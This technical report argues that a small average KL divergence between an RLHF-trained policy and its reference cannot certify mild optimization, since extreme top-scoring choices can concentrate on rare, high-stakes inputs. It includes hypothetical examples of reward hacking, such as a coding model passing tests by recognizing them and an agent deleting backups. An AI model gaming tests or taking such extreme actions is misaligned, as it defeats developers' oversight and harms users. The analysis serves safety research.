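# When a small average divergence hides extreme choices on rare inputs

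## What an average divergence measures and what it is taken to show

The *average divergence* between a trained policy and a reference policy measures in a single number how far training has moved a system's behaviour from its starting point. People who train language models watch it to judge how hard a training run has pushed the model toward a high score. A small value can look like evidence that the model optimizes only mildly, but whether it is depends on what goes into the average.

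A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each *input*, which is the prompt, state or situation in which the policy acts. For a language model, an action can be a whole reply or a single next token, one of the word fragments that make up its text. The *reference policy* is the one a policy is compared with, usually the same model before the training stage in question.

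Such comparisons became routine with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic recipe. Developers start from a language model that can follow instructions, collect human judgements about which replies are better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. A reinforcement learning algorithm then samples replies from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to raise its scores. The reward model's output is a *proxy score*, a measurable but imperfect stand-in for what the developers want.

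Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the harm from optimizing against an imperfect reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized language models against these proxies. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the initial policy, so that they could say where the fall begins.

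### Divergence on a single input

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio between two sets of probabilities. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference $\pi_0$ on one input $x$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} .$$

The *per-input divergence* is zero when the two policies behave identically on $x$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

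Suppose only two replies are possible. The reference gives the ordinary one with probability 0.9 and an unusual, high-scoring one with probability 0.1. If training moves the policy to 0.5 for each, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx -0.29+0.80=0.51$ nats. If the trained policy always gives the unusual reply, the divergence is $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ nats. In general, when a policy always takes the same action, the divergence is the logarithm of one over the reference probability of that action. For an action the reference takes once in a thousand times, that is 6.9 nats.

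The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. When it is weighted by the reference's probabilities, it is 0.37 nats for the 50–50 policy and infinite for the policy that always gives the unusual reply, because that policy has dropped a reply the reference still uses. RLHF mostly uses the version weighted by the trained policy. Lambert points out that this version becomes large when the new model puts substantial probability on replies that were unlikely under the reference, which is the kind of change developers worry about.

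### Averages over prompts, tokens and states

A deployed policy meets many inputs. The average divergence takes the per-input divergence and averages it over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs:

$$\bar D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) formulate training as maximizing the expected proxy score subject to $\bar D\le K$, where $K$ is the divergence budget. The average divergence $\bar D$ depends on $\mathcal{D}$ as well as on the two policies. The same two models can have quite different average divergences on mathematics questions and on requests for medical advice, and a prompt that $\mathcal{D}$ leaves out contributes nothing to the average.

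A different average runs over the tokens inside a reply. A language model chooses each token after reading the prompt and the text so far (the prefix), so the divergence of a whole reply breaks up into a sum over positions. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write it as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

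Dividing the total divergence by the sequence length gives a per-token figure, which can look tiny when the total is not. For example, 0.02 nats per token over 200 tokens adds up to 4 nats.

Software libraries average divergences in different ways. Hugging Face documents several conventions for TRL, the open-source library it maintains for training language models. In the *PPO Trainer* documentation, the penalty is the sum of the per-token divergences over the reply. The *GRPO Trainer* documentation describes a loss, which includes the KL term, that was originally averaged within each reply and then across replies. Another version averages over the tokens of all replies together.

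The choice of averaging method can change the reported divergence by a factor of hundreds. For example, suppose one prompt gets a 10-token reply with a divergence of 0.5 nats at every position, and another gets a 990-token reply with no divergence. Summing the divergence over each reply and averaging the two totals gives 2.5 nats. Averaging within each reply first gives 0.25 nats per token, and pooling all the tokens gives 0.005. All three figures correctly describe the same behaviour, but a reader who sees only "KL: 0.005" could easily misjudge it.

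The remaining average is over the states that the trained policy itself reaches, since the prefixes in the sum above come from that policy. Comparing the two policies on prefixes sampled from the reference can give a very different result. Suppose the first token decides between a common branch and a rare one. The reference enters the rare branch with probability 0.01 and the trained policy with probability 0.5. At the next step, the two policies differ by 3 nats in the rare branch and agree in the common one. On the reference's prefixes, the second step contributes $0.01\times 3=0.03$ nats. On the trained policy's own prefixes, it contributes 1.5. The first step contributes about 1.61 nats either way, so the total is 1.64 nats with the reference's prefixes and 3.11 with the trained policy's.

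Researchers sometimes use the reference's prefixes on purpose, because they can collect them once and keep them. Entesari and colleagues do this in a method that adds small vectors to a model's internal states while it generates text. They prove that the gradient of their approximate penalty matches that of the full divergence to first order in the size of those vectors, but warn that this does not guarantee accuracy for large interventions. The same problem can be worse for an agent that takes many steps in the world, because its earlier actions determine which situations it meets later, and a log of the reference's situations may not include them.

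Without further qualification, "average divergence" means the divergence of whole replies, computed on the trained policy's own prefixes and averaged over inputs.

### The KL penalty and why developers report the average

Most RLHF implementations make divergence part of the training objective. They subtract it from the proxy score $\hat r$, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

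The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the proxy score must rise to justify more divergence. At $\beta=0.05$, the default in Hugging Face's PPO trainer, an extra nat of divergence must raise the score by at least 0.05 points. The exact optimum reweights each of the reference's replies by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. Lambert says the penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting so far that it exploits the reward model's errors and produces, for example, repeated text or fluent mathematics with wrong answers.

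The penalty already uses the log-ratios, so reporting their average takes almost no extra computation. The trainer samples a reply, looks up the log-probability that each model gives it, subtracts one from the other and takes the mean over the batch. A reliable figure for one prompt would require many sampled replies to that prompt. In the two-reply example, the 50–50 policy lies 0.51 nats from the reference, but a single sampled reply yields a log-ratio of either −0.59 or +1.61. Averaging over a batch of different prompts removes most of this noise, but it also hides the divergence on each individual prompt.

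The average is also useful for running an experiment. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends looking first at the average divergence and the mean reward. Lambert notes that a very large divergence can reveal a bug or a broken model. He also reports that Shenfeld and colleagues used the average divergence on a new task's inputs to predict how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Their average was weighted by the original model's probabilities. The fit is impressive, but the amount of forgetting is also an aggregate.

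Average divergence is the standard horizontal axis in research on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with $R=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty's). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

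Not every training run records the average divergence. Hugging Face's trainer for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt, leaves the KL penalty off by default. Its documentation calls this common practice and says the trainer logs the divergence only when the penalty is on. Developers who keep the default have to measure the average separately if they want it.

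### From a small average to a mild optimizer

Comparing three idealized agents clarifies what "mild" means. A *maximizer* takes the action with the highest score. A *satisficer* accepts any action whose score reaches some threshold. *When to use quantilization* defines a *quantilizer* as an agent that takes a random action from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, with the actions sorted by expected score. The base distribution corresponds to the reference policy here.

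Maximizers are risky because a score seldom covers everything its designers care about, so the top-scoring action may be one that nobody intended. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, which does so without taking into account whether it causes a crash. Satisficing, which accepts any action that scores above a threshold, is a loose remedy because building a maximizer is one way to clear the threshold. Quantilizing is tighter because it makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the reference does. If harm is never negative, a quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the reference's, or ten times for the top 10% of actions ($q = 0.1$). *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal with a heap of apples, one of which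 is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in its top fraction $q$ by $1/q$ and drops the rest, so its divergence from the reference is $\ln(1/q)$, or 2.3 nats for the top 10% and 4.6 for the top 1%. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score, produces divergences of similar size. Gao and colleagues use the formula $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 6 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

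A policy 2 or 3 nats from its reference seems to select about as hard as a quantilizer that draws from the top 5 to 14% of ordinary behaviour. This report examines the inference that a policy only a few nats from its reference on average must be a mild optimizer. If this held, developers could use a single easily computed number, already in many training logs, to certify that a model does not select for extreme actions, without having to trust the reward model or understand the network's internals.

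The idea has respectable support. Aouad and colleagues write that the budget $K$ constrains "optimization pressure", and they describe a limit on divergence as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. They also prove a result that comes close to justifying the inference. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference selects replies independently of their rewards. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the average gain over the reference to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With a budget of 2 nats, no policy can beat the reference by more than two standard deviations on average.

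A second ceiling in the same theorem depends on the data. With $M$ human comparisons, the gain cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Past that point, a larger divergence budget adds no true reward and risks overoptimizing the proxy. Both ceilings limit the gain that training can achieve on average across prompts, but the theorem does not limit the gain on any individual prompt.

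Gao and colleagues, whose curves did much to establish the KL scale, advised against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for a comparable amount of optimization. Some changes to a policy increase divergence without changing either score. They also noted that a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

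Inferring mild behavior from a small average divergence in nats also assumes that the divergence is even across inputs. This holds for a quantilizer with a fixed $q$ and for best-of-$n$ with a fixed $n$, which apply the same degree of selection to every input, so their average divergence equals their divergence on each input. The KL penalty does not force a trained policy to be even in this way. It applies only to the average, so training can concentrate divergence on the inputs where it raises the score most, even while the average stays small.

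## How much extreme choice fits inside a small average

*Concentrated maximization* means choosing top-scoring actions on a small share of inputs while matching the reference policy everywhere else. In the simplest case, the policy acts as a quantilizer on that small share, and its average divergence has an exact formula.

### The price of a rare quantilizer

Let $e$ be the share of inputs on which the policy departs from the reference (a share here, not the base of natural logarithms), and let $q$ be the top fraction of actions it draws from on those inputs. The divergence is $\ln(1/q)$ on those inputs, as for any quantilizer, and zero on the rest. Averaging over inputs gives

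$$\bar D=(1-e)\cdot 0+e\cdot\ln\frac{1}{q}=e\ln\frac{1}{q}.$$

Ties can make the divergence slightly lower than $\ln(1/q)$, because actions tied exactly at the score threshold share the remaining probability, as in the closed-form definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Without ties, $\ln(1/q)$ is the smallest divergence on the input that a policy can have if it always stays within the top fraction $q$.

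The average divergence is proportional to $e$ but grows only with the logarithm of how selective the policy is. Moving from the top thousandth of actions to the top millionth doubles the divergence on an affected input, from 6.9 nats to 13.8. A policy can therefore become a thousand times more selective at the same average if half as many inputs are affected.

Some researchers allow for this unevenness on purpose. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) study how later fine-tuning damages a model's earlier safety training in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They assume that the fine-tuned policy's divergence from the starting policy stays within a fixed limit on average over prompts, and they point out that the limit need not hold for each prompt. Fine-tuning on mathematics can then change the answers to mathematics questions a great deal, as the developers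 want, while the model stays close to the starting policy on average.

### Three policies with one average

The formula makes it easy to build policies that behave very differently and have almost the same average divergence.

| Policy | Share of inputs affected | Actions it draws from on those inputs | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | top 98.63% | $\ln(1/0.9863)\approx 0.0138$ nats |
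| Top-quarter | 1% | top 25% | $0.01\times\ln 4\approx 0.0139$ nats |
| Top-millionth | 0.1% | top 0.0001% | $0.001\times\ln 1{,}000{,}000\approx 0.0138$ nats |

The uniform policy discards only the worst-scoring 1.4% of the reference's actions and otherwise leaves behaviour unchanged. The top-quarter policy selects about as strongly as drawing replies from the reference until one scores in its top quarter, which takes four draws on average. Finding each of the top-millionth policy's extreme replies this way would take a million draws on average.

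Suppose each policy handles 100,000 requests a day. The reference, uniform and top-quarter policies would each produce a top-millionth action about once every ten days, while the top-millionth policy would produce about 100 a day. A training log that recorded only the average divergence would show the same 0.014 nats for the uniform, top-quarter and top-millionth policies.

### How often extremes can occur

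The average does still impose limits. One of them follows from the fact that a divergence is never negative. If a share $s$ of inputs each has a divergence above $t$, those inputs alone contribute more than $s\times t$ to the average. This is Markov's inequality, and for divergence it reads

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)> t\Big]\le\frac{\bar D}{t}.$$

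With an average divergence of 0.0138 nats, at most 1.4% of inputs can have a divergence of 1 nat or more, and at most 0.1% can have one of 13.8 nats or more. The top-millionth policy reaches the second limit, since 0.1% of its inputs have a divergence of 13.8 nats and the others have none. A tighter limit would therefore require knowing more than the average.

The same arithmetic applies to the tokens inside one reply. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) train small language models to reason like a larger teacher model. They penalize each token the student produces by the negative log-probability that the teacher assigns to it. This is a penalty on the sampled token, not a KL divergence. A limit of $d$ on the average penalty over $T$ tokens allows a penalty of up to $Td$ on a single token. With a limit of 0.5 nats and 200 tokens, that is 100 nats. The student can therefore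 make a severe logical error and offset it with a long stretch of text to which the teacher assigns high probability.

Zimmer and colleagues instead cap the running average at every point in the reply, so later text cannot make up for an earlier error. Under the same limit of 0.5 nats, the tenth token can diverge by at most 5 nats. This maximum still grows with position, because tokens with low divergence early in the reply leave room for a larger divergence later.

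Markov's inequality bounds the fraction of inputs with a large divergence, but a developer may care more about how often the policy takes extreme actions. Call an action extreme if it lies in the top millionth of the reference's actions on its input, so the reference takes an extreme action with probability $\delta=10^{-6}$ on every input. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the trained policy takes an extreme action on input $x$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p(x)$ over inputs. We can bound $\bar p$ using the average divergence in two steps.

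The first step replaces each full distribution over replies with a yes-or-no outcome, extreme or not. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase a KL divergence, a fact known as the data processing inequality. The divergence on an input is therefore at least the *binary divergence* between the two probabilities,

$$d(p\,\|\,\delta)=p\ln\frac{p}{\delta}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\delta}.$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this step to calculate how much a language model must change to solve a hard mathematics problem reliably. By its formula, raising the success rate from one in a thousand to one in two requires at least 2.8 nats of divergence on that problem, whatever else changes in the model's replies.

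The second step averages over inputs. The binary divergence is convex in $p$, meaning that its graph curves upward, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average probability. This is Jensen's inequality. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) combines the same two steps to pass from divergences on separate items to one divergence between average probabilities. For a policy and its reference, the result is

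$$\bar D\ \ge\ d(\bar p\,\|\,\delta).$$

Setting the left side to 0.0138 nats and solving for $\bar p$ gives about 0.0021, so extreme actions can make up at most about 0.2% of the policy's actions, however it distributes them over inputs. This cap is guaranteed, but it is about 2,000 times the reference's rate.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a simpler rule for very rare actions. With a fixed divergence budget $\varepsilon$, the largest probability a policy can give to an action of reference probability $\delta$ approaches $\varepsilon/\ln(1/\delta)$ as $\delta$ shrinks. Here the rule gives 0.1%, half the exact cap, because one in a million is not rare enough for the approximation to be close. Russo also shows that a budget on the chi-squared divergence is far stricter. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared deviation of the probability ratio from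 one, so a ratio of a million weighs much more than under a logarithm. A chi-squared budget of 0.0138 would cap extreme actions at about 0.012%.

### Where they can occur

The policy that reaches the 0.2% cap takes an extreme action with probability 0.21% on every input and otherwise samples the remaining actions in the reference's proportions. The top-millionth policy takes only half as many extreme actions at the same average divergence, because it takes them with certainty on a few inputs and almost never on the rest.

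If extreme actions make up 0.1% of behaviour and are spread evenly across inputs, the lowest possible average divergence is 0.0059 nats. If they all fall on one fixed 0.1% of inputs, it is 0.0138. The additional 0.0079 nats is the *mutual information* between the input and whether the action is extreme, which measures how much knowing the input helps predict an extreme action. Concentrating the extreme actions therefore adds little to the minimum divergence, and an average of 0.0138 nats alone cannot show whether a policy has concentrated them. The increase is the same whichever inputs the policy singles out, as long as they make up the same share of the total.

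For some uses, it is enough to cap how often extreme actions occur. Suppose an extreme action does the same limited amount of harm on every input, as it might for a chatbot whose worst replies each waste a few minutes of a user's time. The expected harm from top-millionth actions is then at most 0.21% of the harm one of them does, whichever inputs they occur on. A small average divergence also limits changes in average quality. Sabbaghi and colleagues calculate that the largest fall in mean reward among all policies within a small average divergence $\rho$ is approximately $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the reward, or 0.17 standard deviations at 0.0138 nats.

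The guarantee is much less useful when the stakes are uneven. Suppose an agent handles a million requests, and 1,000 of them let it do something hard to reverse, such as deleting a company's backups. An extreme action does 1 unit of harm on an ordinary request and 10,000 on a dangerous one. The top-millionth policy takes extreme actions on 1,000 requests. If these are a random selection, about one of them will be dangerous, and the total harm will be about 11,000 units. If they are exactly the dangerous ones, the total will be 10 million. The average divergence (0.0138 nats) and the frequency of extreme actions are the same in both cases.

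Such an overlap need not be accidental, because a request that gives an agent control over large sums of money offers unusual ways both to earn a high score and to do damage. Whether the two tend to coincide is an empirical question, and the average divergence provides no evidence about it.

Even if the stakes are equal on every input, the guarantee depends on a limit to how much harm one action can do. The post *when to use quantilization* covers the case without that limit, where the designer knows only that the reference's expected hidden harm is small. Any action the new policy takes much more often than the reference might cause all of that harm. The limit on the new policy's expected harm then depends on the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which is a million on the inputs where the top-millionth policy departs from the reference. That policy's average hidden harm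 could be about 1,000 times the reference's, compared with 1.01 times for the uniform policy and 1.03 times for the top-quarter policy.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy score has a heavy enough upper tail under the reference policy, another policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence close to zero. However, the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

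### Larger averages

An average of 0.0138 nats per reply is also much smaller than what ordinary training produces. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and one Mistral model for safety, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of math problems. They varied the learning rate, trained for one or two passes over the data, and either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Most runs ended within 0.3 nats per token of their starting model. Near that value, helpfulness dropped sharply in every model.

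A 200-token reply at 0.3 nats per token has a total divergence of 60 nats. That is more than four times what a policy needs to choose a top-millionth reply on every input, so neither limit rules that out. At an average of 2 nats per reply, the limits do constrain the policy, but only loosely. It could always choose top-millionth replies on 14% of inputs, or choose them 18% of the time if it spread them evenly across all inputs.

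### Why nearly impossible actions stay visible

A small average makes some kinds of extreme behaviour hard to hide. The figure of 13.8 nats assumes that the policy draws from the whole top millionth of the reference's replies, in the reference's own proportions. That set can contain a huge number of texts, each far less likely than one in a million. A policy that repeats one exact text diverges more, because its divergence depends on the probability of that text alone. If the reference gives a particular 200-token reply a log-probability of −200, repeating it word for word on 0.1% of inputs adds 0.2 nats to the average, about 14 times as much as drawing from the top millionth on the same inputs.

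Kwa and colleagues calculated a much more extreme case. They ran an automated search for token sequences that would get a high score from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The search changes tokens to raise the score and does not need the result to look like anything a language model would write. Llama 2-chat, their reference policy, gave the best sequence a log-probability of −1339.70, or roughly one chance in $10^{582}$. They then considered a policy that behaves like Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and outputs this sequence the other 1%. Its divergence is approximately

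$$0.01\times\big(1339.70+\ln 0.01\big)=13.35\ \text{nats}.$$

(The paper prints the formula with a sign reversed, but the total is right.) An average of 13.35 nats is almost a thousand times that of the three policies above, and a developer watching the log could hardly miss it. Concentrating the behavior would not hide it either, because if the policy output the sequence every time on a fixed 1% of prompts, the average would be 13.40 nats. The policy's mean score would rise by only about 0.02 points. Kwa and colleagues note that selecting the reference's own high-scoring replies would raise the score far more for the same divergence.

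A policy that draws from the top millionth on 1% of inputs has an average divergence of 0.14 nats. The average depends on how often the policy makes an unlikely choice as well as on how unlikely that choice is, so even the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would fit within an average of 0.0138 nats if the policy produced it once in about 100,000 replies.

A small average can therefore reassure a developer who worries that a model has begun to produce high-scoring gibberish on one prompt in a hundred. It is much less reassuring about replies that the reference would write once in a million attempts, which may be fluent and look ordinary. For example, a coding model might write a neat program that passes the tests by recognizing them. If the reference would do this only once in a million tries, and the trained model did it on one task in a thousand, the average divergence would rise by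 0.0138 nats.

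## Where training with a KL penalty spends its divergence

A small average divergence allows extreme choices on a few inputs, but training won't necessarily produce them. The KL penalty is $\beta$ per nat on every input, so training gains most by diverging where this raises the proxy score most. At the optimum, an input's rarity does not reduce the divergence on it. Real training usually stops short of that optimum, which can leave the divergence either more or less evenly spread across inputs.

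### The optimum on each input

Let $w(x)$ be the share of training inputs that are $x$. The penalized objective is then a weighted sum with one term for each input:

$$\sum_x w(x)\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the policy can set its behaviour on each input without affecting any other. Maximizing the sum then means maximizing each bracket separately. To find the maximum, define a new distribution that multiplies each reply's reference probability by the exponential of its score over $\beta$:

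$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition turns the bracket into

$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, so the bracket is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. At $\beta=1$, if one reply scores 2 points more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$.

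*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the formula to information theory papers by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference as a prior belief and the exponentiated score as evidence. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, reach the same formula by minimizing the divergence subject to a minimum expected score.

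The optimal policy for an input does not depend on the input's frequency $w(x)$, because $w(x)$ multiplies the score and the penalty equally. An input that makes up one in a million requests has the same optimal policy as it would if it made up half of them, even though it adds far less to the average divergence.

### Divergence grows with the variance of the scores

How far the optimum moves on an input depends on how the scores of the reference's replies are distributed there. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that $Z(x)$ is the moment generating function of those scores, evaluated at $1/\beta$. The logarithm of a moment generating function has a standard expansion:

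$$\ln Z(x)=\frac{\mu}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^3}+\cdots$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the score under the reference on input $x$, and $\kappa_3$ measures skew, which is positive when high scores have the longer tail. The optimum's expected score is the derivative of $\ln Z(x)$ with respect to $1/\beta$. Its divergence is that expected score divided by $\beta$, minus $\ln Z(x)$, which gives

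$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\beta^3}+\cdots$$

For small changes, the first term dominates. The per-input divergence is then approximately the variance of the score under the reference divided by $2\beta^2$, so an input whose scores have ten times the standard deviation receives a hundred times the divergence. If the scores are normally distributed, the first term is exact for changes of any size. The optimum moves the bell curve up by $\sigma^2/\beta$, or $\sigma/\beta$ standard deviations, and leaves its width unchanged.

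The approximation also explains a pattern that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained by their Bayesian account. They cite Bai and colleagues, who found that the mean score during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. To first order, the average gain at the optimum is the average variance divided by $\beta$, and the average divergence is the average variance divided by $2\beta^2$, so as $\beta$ changes, the gain grows with the square root of the average divergence. A policy that moved every input by the same number of standard deviations would also produce a square-root curve, but with a lower slope. A developer therefore can't tell from the curve's shape how evenly the policy has diverged across inputs.

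### An example with two kinds of input

Suppose that on 99% of inputs, competent replies score about the same, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the other 1%, replies range from useless to excellent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Scores are normally distributed in both cases, and $\beta=1$.

On the common inputs, the optimum's divergence is $0.1^2/2=0.005$ nats. On the rare ones it is $3^2/2=4.5$ nats. The average is

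$$0.99\times0.005+0.01\times4.5\approx0.05\ \text{nats},$$

and 90% of it comes from the rare inputs. On a common input, the mean score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, to the reference's 54th *percentile*, which means that 54% of the reference's replies to that input score lower. On a rare input it rises by three standard deviations, to the 99.87th percentile. If the policy had spread its 0.05 nats evenly, the mean score would be at about the 62nd percentile everywhere.

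This optimum is less extreme than a policy that always draws from the top millionth of replies on rare inputs. About 4% of its replies to rare inputs fall in the top millionth, which makes such replies roughly 400 times as common across all inputs as they are under the reference.

Only the ratio $\sigma/\beta$ matters, so with $\beta=0.05$ the same results follow from standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.15. A thirtyfold difference in spread is plausible. Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, and the gap between two scores represents the log-odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply. On a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, people choose between two typical replies almost at random. With a standard deviation of 3, they would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 97% of the time at the average gap.

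The units of the score affect where the optimal policy diverges most. If a trading agent's score is its profit in dollars, scores vary most on the tasks that involve the most money, so the objective itself leads to the most extreme actions where the stakes are highest. If every task is instead graded from 1 to 10, scores may vary as much for small sums as for large ones, in which case the objective no longer concentrates divergence on high-stakes tasks.

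Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note, and this can make choices on rare inputs more extreme. Suppose the rare inputs in the example fall from 1% to 0.1% of the total, and the developer holds the average at 0.05 nats. The average would drop if $\beta$ stayed the same, so $\beta$ has to fall to about 0.44. The divergence on each rare input then grows from 4.5 nats to about 24, and the mean score there moves from 3 standard deviations above the reference's to almost 7. Making high-variance inputs rarer increases the divergence on each one when the average is fixed, but not when $\beta$ is fixed, because an input's frequency then cancels.

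### When the variance is misleading

The variance approximation can fail badly when a reply is very rare under the reference and scores much better than the others. Suppose a coding task gives 1 point for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and the reference passes once in a million attempts. The variance of the score is then about $10^{-6}$, so at $\beta=0.05$ the approximation predicts a divergence of 0.0002 nats.

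The exact optimum multiplies the weight of each passing reply by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Passing replies then have 485 times the total weight of failing ones, so the optimal policy passes 99.8% of the time. Its divergence is 13.8 nats, nearly 70,000 times the prediction. In general, the optimal policy switches to a rare kind of reply once that reply's score advantage exceeds about $\beta\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference. Here the threshold is 0.69 points, and passing earns 1 point.

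Low variance under the reference therefore doesn't prove that the penalized optimum stays close to the reference. The optimum also scales the reference probabilities of a correct program and one that passes by recognizing the tests by the same factor, since both get the same score.

### Methods that spread divergence evenly

Best-of-$n$ sampling, by contrast, compares replies only by their rank on the same input, so multiplying every score on a prompt by 100 doesn't change which of ten replies it picks. Best-of-10 would diverge by the same 1.4 nats on both kinds of input above, if exact repeats among the ten replies are unlikely.

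That condition is stricter than having no tied scores. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the usual formula, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, is an upper bound on the divergence for each prompt and can be far too high. In their example, a prompt has two equally likely replies with different scores, so the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats for any $n$, while the formula grows without limit. If no reply has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. This error is usually negligible for long replies, but it can be large for a prompt that asks for "yes" or "no".

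Best-of-$n$ therefore spreads its divergence only approximately evenly across inputs, but the upper limit on that divergence holds for every input. It also makes no reply more than $n$ times as likely as the reference does, the same guarantee a quantilizer gives with $q=1/n$.

Training can get a similar result by replacing each score with its percentile. In Matrenok and colleagues' method, the developer samples replies from the reference for each prompt, scores them, and rewards a training reply with the share of these samples that score no higher. When scores are continuous, the percentile rewards of reference replies are uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt. $Z(x)$ is therefore $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ on every prompt, and the divergence of the optimum is also the same on every prompt. In the two-type example with $\beta=1$, that divergence would be 0.041 nats on both kinds of input. Replies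 would average the 58th percentile on both, compared with the 53rd and 98th when training on raw scores.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same transformation, counting ties as half, and reports that it reduces exploitation of the reward model's errors. Balashankar's group wanted the trained model's replies to beat the reference model's more often, and Matrenok and colleagues wanted a simpler training method. Neither group was trying to stop a policy from concentrating its divergence.

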